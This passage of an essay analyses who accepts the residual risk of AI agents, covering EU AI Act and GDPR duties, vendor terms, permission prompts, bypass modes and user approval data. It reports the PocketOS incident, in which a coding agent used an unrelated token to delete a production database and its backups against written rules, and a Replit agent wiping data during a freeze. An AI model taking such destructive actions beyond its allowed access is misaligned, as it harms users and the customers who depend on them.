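The deployer's strictest duty, in Article 26(5), is to suspend use of a system when it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may lead to the system "presenting a risk". The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Every AI system presents some risk in the ordinary sense, so the duty needs a narrower definition. Article 79(1) takes one from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs the surveillance of products on the EU market. A product presents a risk if it can harm protected interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose or foreseeable use. For AI, Article 79 limits these interests to health, safety and fundamental rights.

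This definition appears to give the deployer some power to accept risk. The retailer need not suspend the screening agent while the residual risk is reasonable and acceptable, and somebody at the retailer has to decide whether it still is. The retailer also chose to use the agent. If its managers know about the 200 wrongful rejections, compare them with the mistakes of human recruiters and keep using the agent, they have made an informed decision to take that risk.

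But the retailer does not set the limit. The regulation refers to what is "considered" reasonable and acceptable, again without naming anyone. Market surveillance authorities apply the definition to products from many companies, so the limit can hardly depend on how much risk one customer is willing to take with other people's rights. The deployer also does not have to be sure that the system has crossed the limit, because "reason to consider" that it "may" do so is enough.

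Suppose the retailer finds that the agent wrongly rejects 600 applicants a year instead of 200, and that most of the additional ones are over 50. The retailer's head of personnel must suspend the agent, because she has reason to consider that it discriminates by age. She cannot sign an acceptance of the risk and keep using the agent, as a US authorizing official could after deciding that the need for it outweighed the danger. Her signature would serve mainly as evidence that she knew of the problem, and the company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If wrongful rejections had risen only from 200 to 210, with no pattern among the applicants, she could probably have continued using it.

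A deployer can therefore refuse any residual risk and can accept risk below the legal limit, but it has no power to accept more. Its power to accept risk below the limit comes from a company's ordinary freedom to run its business, not from Article 26. The article also doesn't require the deployer to name a person who exercises that power or to record a decision. The retailer could follow the instructions, monitor the agent and keep every log even if nobody at the company had accepted the agent's residual risk.

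The duty also refers only to use in accordance with the instructions, so it does not literally apply to a deployer that has departed from them, although that deployer is already in breach of Article 26(1). The Act sets out no procedure for ending a suspension. Presumably the retailer may resume use once it no longer has reason to think the agent exceeds the limit, for instance after the provider has repaired the agent and new tests show the improvement. A cautious company would consult the authority first.

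The deployer of the customer-service agent has no duty to suspend it, because Article 26 covers only high-risk systems. Article 79 refers to AI systems generally, so an authority could evaluate the agent if it had reason to think that leaked addresses endangered customers. However, the Act contains few requirements that the agent could have broken.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can unintentionally take on the provider's duties, including the duty to judge residual risk. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen.

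| What the deployer does | At the retailer | Effect on the residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | Brands the screening agent as its own | The software firm's tests still describe the agent, but the retailer must make the judgement |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Replaces the model that reads the applications | The firm's tests may no longer describe the agent |
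| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | Has the customer-service agent sort job applications | Nobody has judged the risk of this use |

When a company puts its own brand on a system, a contract may assign the obligations differently. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider whose assessment covers later changes therefore gives its customers more freedom to modify the system, much as FDA's change control plans do for device manufacturers.

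Deployers are most likely to become providers of a high-risk agent by accident when they change its purpose, because this may require no technical work. A store manager could paste forty job applications into the retailer's customer-service agent and ask for the best five. If the retailer made this a practice, the agent would become high-risk and the retailer would become its provider. The retailer would then need a risk management system, tests and a declaration of conformity, and it probably has none of these.

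When a deployer becomes the provider in one of these ways, the original provider stops being the provider of that system and must help the new one. Since the July amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", which is close to what anyone needs to judge residual risk. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Providers already have a reason to exclude high-risk uses, because the Commission's draft guidelines would otherwise treat their general-purpose systems as high-risk, and this exemption gives them another. The retailer may therefore have to judge the screening risk of its customer-service agent without help from the company that understands the agent best.

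Contracts can fill some of the gap. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, except where a supplier makes a tool or component public under an open-source licence. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough for agents. They call the division of knowledge and control among so many parties a "many-hands problem". They find it hardest to solve for the makers of the agent's tools, because the Act often treats them as neither model providers nor system providers and leaves most of their duties to the contract. A small provider may struggle to negotiate such a contract with a large software company.

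### Assessments before the first use

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of such services. A public hospital that bought the screening agent would have to do the assessment, but the retailer would not, though applicants to both face the same risk of discrimination.

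In its assessment, the hospital would describe how and how often it will use the agent, who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer, how staff will oversee the agent, and what the hospital will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but would not have to wait for a reply. The assessment gives whoever accepts the risk better information, but it doesn't require anyone to accept the risk or even to find it acceptable.

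National law could add that step. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so member states may require more rigorous scrutiny before deployment. The provider's duties, by contrast, are the same throughout the EU. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the assessment because its scope is narrow and it is done only once or periodically, although agents may change their behaviour regularly. Article 27 does require a deployer to update the information when it considers that something has changed, but this depends on someone noticing the change, as do the triggers in NIST's ongoing authorization.

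EU privacy law is stricter about high residual risk, and it applies to both of the retailer's agents. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (the "controller") must carry out an impact assessment if the use is likely to create a high risk for individuals. Under Article 36, it must consult the data protection authority before starting if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate the risk". Data protection authorities take this to mean a risk that remains high after the organisation has applied the safeguards it can, although the wording could also be read to cover any use that would be dangerous without safeguards.

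The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, and six more in complex cases. If it thinks the plan would break the GDPR, for example because the organisation has done too little to reduce the risk, it must give written advice and can prohibit the processing. Unlike any of the AI Act's duties on deployers, this process stops an organisation from simply accepting a high residual risk to personal data and beginning.

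The organisation still decides whether the remaining risk is high, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. For the customer-service agent, the retailer could argue that revealing 6 addresses a year poses a tiny risk to any one customer. The authority might reply that the harm could be irreversible for a woman whose violent former husband learns where she lives. If the retailer first changes the agent so that it never displays an address, it can more credibly conclude that no high risk remains. If it consults the authority and gets no reply within the time limit, it may start, but the lack of a reply doesn't count as approval, and the authority can still intervene later.

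## The case for letting the end user accept the risk

Federal agencies, device manufacturers and AI providers judge residual risk for other people. Vendors of personal and coding agents mostly leave that judgement to the end user, and there are good reasons to do so.

### Why the user may be the right person

An agent's risk depends heavily on what it can reach, and the user usually decides that. A coding agent can do little harm on a blank rented machine but a great deal on a laptop that holds the only copy of a doctoral thesis. The vendor does not see either machine in advance. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI stresses that users control the agent's access and choose at what points it must report back or ask permission. An authorizing official has similar powers over a federal system.

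Users also know how much a mistake would hurt them, and they reasonably differ in how much risk they will take for convenience. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream*, a software vendor's critical blog post, quotes a user named Brandon who let an agent read his text messages and log in to his bank. He reasons that "all delegation involves risk". A human assistant could steal his credit card or be fooled by an impostor, and he has traded those risks for others, such as the model's errors and his own mistakes in setting up security. Many people would refuse that trade, but he made it knowing the risks.

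Vendors would also sell different products if they had to answer for every use. Suppose 95% of an agent's subscribers use it cautiously and lose an average of $0.10 a month to its mistakes, while the other 5% connect it to their bank accounts and lose an average of $100. A vendor that had to cover these losses, and could not tell the two groups apart, would need to raise everyone's monthly price by

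0.95 × $0.10 + 0.05 × $100 ≈ $5.10

Cautious users would pay $5.10 for cover worth 10 cents. Some would cancel, and the price would rise again for those who stayed. The vendor might prefer to remove the bank connection, even for people who understood the danger and still wanted the connection. The calculation assumes that the vendor cannot cheaply prevent the losses. If it could, making it pay for them would give it a reason to prevent them.

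### Agents that people run themselves

The argument is stronger still when there is no vendor. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and connect to their messages, files and accounts. Business Today (2026) quotes its tagline: "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The user also picks the AI model, and someone who runs the model on the same computer pays no supplier. The project's maintainers don't know what that person's agent can reach. It is hard to see who other than the user could accept the risk.

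OpenClaw warns in its security guide that no setup is "perfectly secure". It asks users to decide who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can access, much as a company would before deploying an agent. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist doesn't have a deployer's duties.

The maintainers still influence the risk through the default settings. OpenClaw's *Security* page calls these conservative, which is fair for access. On most chat channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code and the agent does not process the message. The defaults for actions are looser. On a computer with one trusted operator, the agent runs commands without asking for approval, which OpenClaw describes as "intentional UX". Users can change the setting, or even the code, but only if they know about the default.

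### Terms, disclaimers and liability caps

Vendors ask users to accept risk in several ways, and the first is the contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, cover its "dots", personal agents that can text their owners unprompted. Under these terms, users decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give a dot, and they are responsible for overseeing it and for its actions and payments. The terms also apply the phrase "at your own risk" to the use of apps that connect ChatGPT to other services.

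Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" that the company's model, Claude, takes for them. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is difficult if the action is an email the agent has already sent. This version of the terms was still posted in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

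Shops have begun to add similar terms. Since March 2026 the US retailer Target has treated purchases by a customer's authorised Gemini agent as "transactions authorized by you", TechSpot reports. EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* explains that customers must give the agent explicit permission, for example to sign in to their accounts or place orders. A clause that ConductAtlas reproduces also requires customers to review what the agent does and promptly report anything unauthorised.

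Disclaimers and caps then limit what the vendor might owe. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their services "as is", without any promise about quality. Anthropic caps its total liability at $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, set the same cap but count twelve months' fees. For someone who pays $20 a month, the caps are $120 and $240. If an agent sent $5,000 of her money to the wrong account and the vendor was at fault, she would still bear at least $4,760 under either contract. Anthropic's terms also require individuals to cover the company's losses from claims connected with their use, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

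Users can change almost nothing in these contracts. Both companies tell anyone who rejects a new version to stop using the service. Moving to a competitor may not help either. Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept duties of loyalty, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. It found that all four shifted risk to the user, and that paying for a higher tier made no material difference. Some of these clauses may not hold up in law. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that most US states let customers reverse certain automated errors whatever the contract says.

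Agreeing to such terms is weak evidence that a user has accepted a risk. The terms mainly determine who pays. A Claude user learns that actions "may not be error free", but not how often they go wrong or what the worst error might be.

### Warnings when a feature is switched on

A warning can be more specific because it appears when the user is about to do something risky. When setting up OpenClaw for the first time, users must confirm they understand that agents are powerful and that full system access is risky. Declining cancels the setup. An automated installation can't show this prompt, so the person writing the script must include the option `--accept-risk`, which OpenClaw's *CLI automation* page calls "the explicit risk acknowledgement". The option doesn't cover third-party plugins, which users must consent to separately after reviewing the plugin's source and what it can do.

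Separate consents are a good idea, since each concerns a narrower risk. But OpenClaw's sample commands already contain `--accept-risk`, so a user who copies one may accept the risk without noticing.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a similar warning when a user first enables the mode that skips permission checks. The dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without those checks. If the user declines, the program closes; otherwise, it saves the answer and normally does not ask again. The vendor decides what such a dialog contains and how often it appears, and the user can only accept or decline.

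Other warnings include advice that users can act on. For its browser agent, OpenAI recommends enabling only the apps a task needs and avoiding prompts like "Check my email and handle everything". Under medical device rules, this advice would count as information for safety, which ranks below a safer design.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. By default, the sandbox typically confines Codex to the current project and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under one common policy, Codex asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's browser agent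 needs the user's input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, and the user can stop it at any time, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

The most useful prompts show exactly what is at stake. In November 2026 OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. A shopper who expected a $140 blender and sees a total of $1,400 knows what she would be agreeing to. A long shell command gives an experienced programmer the same chance to refuse, but most other people would be guessing. (In Claude Code, users accept 93% of manual prompts.)

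Users of Claude Code can write rules that approve some actions in advance and block others, but Anthropic decides which actions trigger a permission prompt by default. Even in Manual mode, for example, the agent can read files in the project folder without one.

### Settings that waive the prompts

Someone who turns the prompts off accepts the risk of everything the agent may then do without asking, as does the executive who sets the retailer's approval limit. This setting is the closest of these instruments to an authorizing official's signature.

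| Agent and setting | What happens to the prompts | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place | The classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud data; repeated blocks bring the prompts back |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Nearly all prompts and safety checks disappear | A few prompts remain, for example before the agent deletes the user's home directory |
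| Codex, full access | Codex never asks, and the sandbox no longer applies | Whatever limits the computer itself imposes |
| OpenClaw, default for one trusted operator | The agent runs commands without asking | Any sandbox or restriction the user adds |

Anthropic warns that Claude Code's auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and that its bypass mode "offers no protection against prompt injection" (hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads). It tells users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments. Users can even turn off the prompt that appears before the agent deletes a home directory by setting a variable whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY".

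The vendor also chooses the default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a research preview, explaining that with constant prompts a user "can't kick off a large task and walk away". By November, auto mode was the default for most interactive sessions. Users who had chosen another mode kept it unless they agreed to switch, but Anthropic switched those who had never chosen one and only notified them. Anthropic decided for these users that they would stop reviewing each action, although they can switch back with a keystroke.

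Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, and it fixes the number of blocked actions after which the prompts return. Users can add their own rules, but the risk they accept by using auto mode still depends on how often the classifier misses a dangerous action.

### Four conditions

The argument from user choice works if the user understands the risk, can refuse it without losing the service, can limit the harm, and is the one harmed.

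To understand the risk, the user needs to know what the agent can access, roughly how often it goes wrong and what damage a failure would do, but not how the model works. The vendor is usually best placed to say how often the agent goes wrong, so how well informed the user's acceptance is depends on what the vendor discloses.

Authority to accept a risk includes the power to refuse it. A programmer has a real choice about bypass mode because she can turn it down and still use the coding agent, whereas a customer who rejects the terms of service cannot use the agent at all. That choice may be adequate for a hobbyist, but it is much less adequate for someone whose job depends on the agent.

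A user can limit harm with a spending cap, a sandbox or a backup. Without such safeguards, a user who accepts the risk can only hope that the agent does no harm.

Almost nobody meets the last condition if it is read strictly. An agent that reads a user's mailbox also reads messages from other people. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer. A more practical version would require the user to bear nearly all of the likely harm.

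### An expert, an employee and a shopper

| Condition | Expert with a disposable machine | Employee told to use an agent | Shopper in the retailer's chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the risk | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Can refuse and keep the service | Yes | Rarely | Only if staff are available instead |
| Can limit the harm | Yes | Within the employer's settings | Barely |
| Is the one harmed | Until the code leaves the machine | Mostly not | Only by some failures |

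The expert runs Claude Code in bypass mode on a virtual machine with no passwords or customer data and no internet access. In Manual mode she would spend 50 minutes a day answering 200 prompts at 15 seconds each. Suppose that without prompts the agent wrecks the machine once in 100 working days, and she loses an eight-hour day of work.

480 minutes / 100 days = 4.8 minutes a day

The user saves about 45 minutes a day by accepting the risk, and no official or vendor is in a better position to decide. But her acceptance covers only what happens on the disposable machine the agent runs on. If she gives the agent a password to a live customer database, she also puts at risk data that can't be discarded like the machine. And once she publishes the agent's code, its faults can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

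Suppose the retailer tells a programmer on its website team to use a coding agent. The retailer's administrators can block Claude Code's auto and bypass modes. They can also restrict where Codex may write and which websites it may reach, as OpenAI does for its own staff. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar division for office agents. Actions that change data need human approval by default, but the agent's author can alter that.

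These controls suit an employer with its own data to protect, but they leave the programmer with little to accept. She may understand the risk and still be unable to refuse it without a dispute with her manager. Most of the harm would fall on the retailer and its customers. When she approves a command, she acts as one of the retailer's controls, and the retailer still has to accept the risk that remains. The one risk she bears herself is blame, because the log will show her approval next to the command that deleted the orders.

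The shopper is in the weakest position to accept the risk. OpenAI's Presence service supplies businesses with customer-facing agents, and each deployment is reviewed, tested and approved before any shopper is involved. If she reaches a retailer's agent through ChatGPT, OpenAI advises her in its service terms to use only business agents "that you know and trust". She may know the shop well, but she cannot know that its controls stop 99% of manipulation attempts, and she cannot lower the refund limit.

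The shopper also can't accept most of the risk, because most of the harm falls on others. Of the 30 successful manipulations a year, 24 cost the retailer money and 6 reveal another customer's address. At most, she could accept the risk that the agent gives her a wrong answer or mishandles her own refund. A Target customer who sends her own agent to buy a blender comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because she chose the agent, gave it permission and can check the order.

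The retailer could still give its customers a real choice. It could write to each of them that it expects the agent to reveal about six addresses a year, and offer to keep their records out of the agent's reach and have employees handle their questions instead. A customer who left her record where it was would have accepted this risk to herself only if she had read the letter.

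## What happens when end users carry the risk

Leaving residual risk to end users is defensible if they really decide to take it, most of the harm falls on them, and the law lets the loss stay with them. The best evidence on whether users really decide comes from coding agents, because vendors can count the answers to millions of permission prompts.

### Whether approving an action is a decision

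Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared with 93% in an earlier count. The rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. The relevant measure is how often users reject dangerous commands.

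Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

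Anthropic was arguing for its own new default, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, though she may also be busier. The company's figures from real sessions agree with the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't.

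The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. People therefore do make decisions about agents when the questions are infrequent and easy to judge, although someone who rejects a plan because it doesn't match the task they had in mind has not necessarily thought about its risks.

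### How habits change

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many eventually stop answering prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

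The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). They seem to supervise by watching the work rather than by approving each step. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood a long task, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes a few seconds.

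Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests instead that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving". The figures fit both explanations. They also depend on which users keep using the agent, since a programmer who lost work to it may have stopped using it long before session 750.

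The study also raises a doubt about refusals. Agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. But if she wanted the agent to drop the idea altogether, her refusal may have blocked only one way of carrying it out, leaving her with less power to refuse than the prompt suggests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so telling people about the danger may not be enough, though heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported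 their own habits. Developers often said they would give agents more autonomy if there were limits on what the agents could do, a clear view of their work, or a way to undo it.

Older research on security warnings found much the same problem. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation. Of the 308 people in their online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which examined more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's equivalent warnings and a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. Design and context therefore make a large difference to whether users heed warnings. A programmer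 who answers 200 mostly harmless prompts a day is very poorly placed to notice a dangerous one.

The retailer has reason to worry about this as well. It set its limit for reviewing refunds at €1,500 on the assumption that the employee would catch every error. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the break-even amount would be

€1,500 / 0.136 ≈ €11,000

and reviewing a €5,000 refund would cost more than it saved. An employee who reads refund requests may do far better than a tester who reads shell commands. The retailer could find out by planting a few false claims among the real ones.

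### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent from Anysphere running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

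The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a database storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets software send Railway commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data.

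The agent sent one command to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the command deleted those too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

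When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession. A language model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the list does show that PocketOS was relying on written rules that the agent was supposed to follow. Nothing in Railway's system enforced them.

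The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored data from a separate set of disaster backups on Sunday evening, but that a three-month gap remained. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

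Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design played a part. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the company's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". On either account, PocketOS did not know what it had left on its computer. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when The Deep Dive published its report.

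### Whether anyone had accepted that risk

On paper, PocketOS probably carried nearly all of the risk. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 13 January 2026, anyone who enables automatic code execution assumes "all risks" of it, expressly including data loss. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had enabled it. Even if it had not, a broader clause makes users bear all risks of using the agent's suggestions. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor added this clause in June 2025. The terms also cap Cursor's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A customer that negotiated its own agreement might have had better terms.

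Railway's position was similar, at least for its largest customers. Its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, excludes liability for lost data and caps Railway's other liability at twelve months' fees. These limits do not apply to gross negligence. Crane does not say which Railway plan PocketOS was on, and he mentions no separate contract with Anthropic.

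These clauses determine who pays for the damage. Someone could have accepted the risk only if they knew that an agent working on a test system could find a token for web domains and use it to erase the live database and its backups.

| Party | What it knew | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agents can run destructive commands, which its project rules forbade | That the token could delete production data |
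| Railway | Its API deleted volumes at once, and some tokens reached a whole account | That an agent would find such a token on this customer's computer |
| Cursor | Its agents had broken instructions before | What the token could do |
| Anthropic | How the model behaved in its own tests | How PocketOS had arranged its systems |
| Car rental businesses | They depended on PocketOS | That any of this was possible |

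Nobody had put these pieces together, so nobody had accepted the risk. PocketOS had merely left it in place.

PocketOS still bears some of the blame. By Crane's own account, Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent from the coding company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. A software company in 2026 could reasonably have listed "an agent may delete our database" as a risk without foreseeing how it would happen. A daily copy stored with another company would have cut the loss from three months of bookings to one day.

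The car rental businesses had no such opportunity. Cursor's terms divide losses between Cursor and PocketOS, but the first people to suffer were PocketOS's customers and the drivers waiting at their counters. Specialists also find responsibility in such cases unclear. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory. The paper concluded that the agents' behaviour raised "unresolved questions" about accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for downstream harm.

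### Which losses the law moves back

Four sources of law limit, in different ways, how far a contract can assign a loss to the user. None of them was written for a case quite like PocketOS.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held an airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal described as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and said customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.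 It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would help a shopper who got wrong information about a refund from a retailer's agent. Unlike most of these rules, it covers purely financial loss. But it applies only if the customer reasonably relied on a false statement, so it would not help someone whose database an agent had deleted.

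California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to compensation and does not override a contract's cap on liability. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was also at fault. Because the law also covers those who use AI, it can work against them. If the car rental businesses sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

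The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. No contract may exclude or limit that liability towards the injured person, so an "as is" clause or a $100 cap has no effect on such a claim. According to the preamble, a manufacturer also cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

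These rules protect only individuals, and only against death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They exclude property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A family could claim against an agent's maker if the agent erased the only copies of their photographs, but PocketOS could not claim if the same command erased its bookings. The rules also don't cover a purely financial loss, such as $5,000 sent to the wrong account, or a breach of privacy on its own.

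The injured person must still show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which probably protects volunteers who contribute to a project like OpenClaw.

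Unfair-terms law can help consumers recover some of the financial losses that product liability doesn't cover. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. A clause that makes a consumer bear the whole cost of an agent's mistake, even when the vendor is at fault, may well fail this test. Even if the clause is struck out, the consumer who lost $5,000 would still have to show that the vendor broke its contract or was negligent.

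The directive does not protect businesses, but some national laws give them limited protection. German courts review standard terms between companies, and British law requires certain exclusions in those terms to be reasonable. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but a company that clicked "accept" will usually find it hard to persuade them to do so.

| Law | Who can use it | What it helps to recover | What stays with the user |
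|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Customers misled by a company's chatbot | Money lost by relying on a wrong answer | Losses that no false statement caused |
| AB 316 | People who sue over harm from AI in California | Nothing by itself, but it removes a defence | Whatever contracts and other defences still exclude |
| Product Liability Directive | Individuals in the EU | Injury, damage to private property, loss of private data | Purely financial loss and all business data |
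| EU unfair-terms law | Consumers | Losses that an unfair clause would have barred, if there is a valid claim | Every loss, if the user is a business |

A business's purely financial losses therefore mostly fall on whichever party the contract assigns them to. PocketOS lost bookings, working days and perhaps customers, and recovering much of that from Cursor or Railway seems unlikely. Negligence law may not help either, because many American courts restrict claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. The exception for gross negligence in Railway's enterprise terms might have been the most promising route, if those terms applied.

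If a shopper relies on a wrong answer, the retailer is in the same position as Air Canada was. The retailer also bears the loss from the 24 wrongful refunds a year, unless its contract lets it pass that loss to its software supplier. It should negotiate that term before the chief operating officer signs, because otherwise she would be accepting a loss that she may believe falls on someone else.

### The moral crumple zone

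Law and contracts determine who pays, but blame can fall on someone else. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, she argues, attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems they were struggling to understand.

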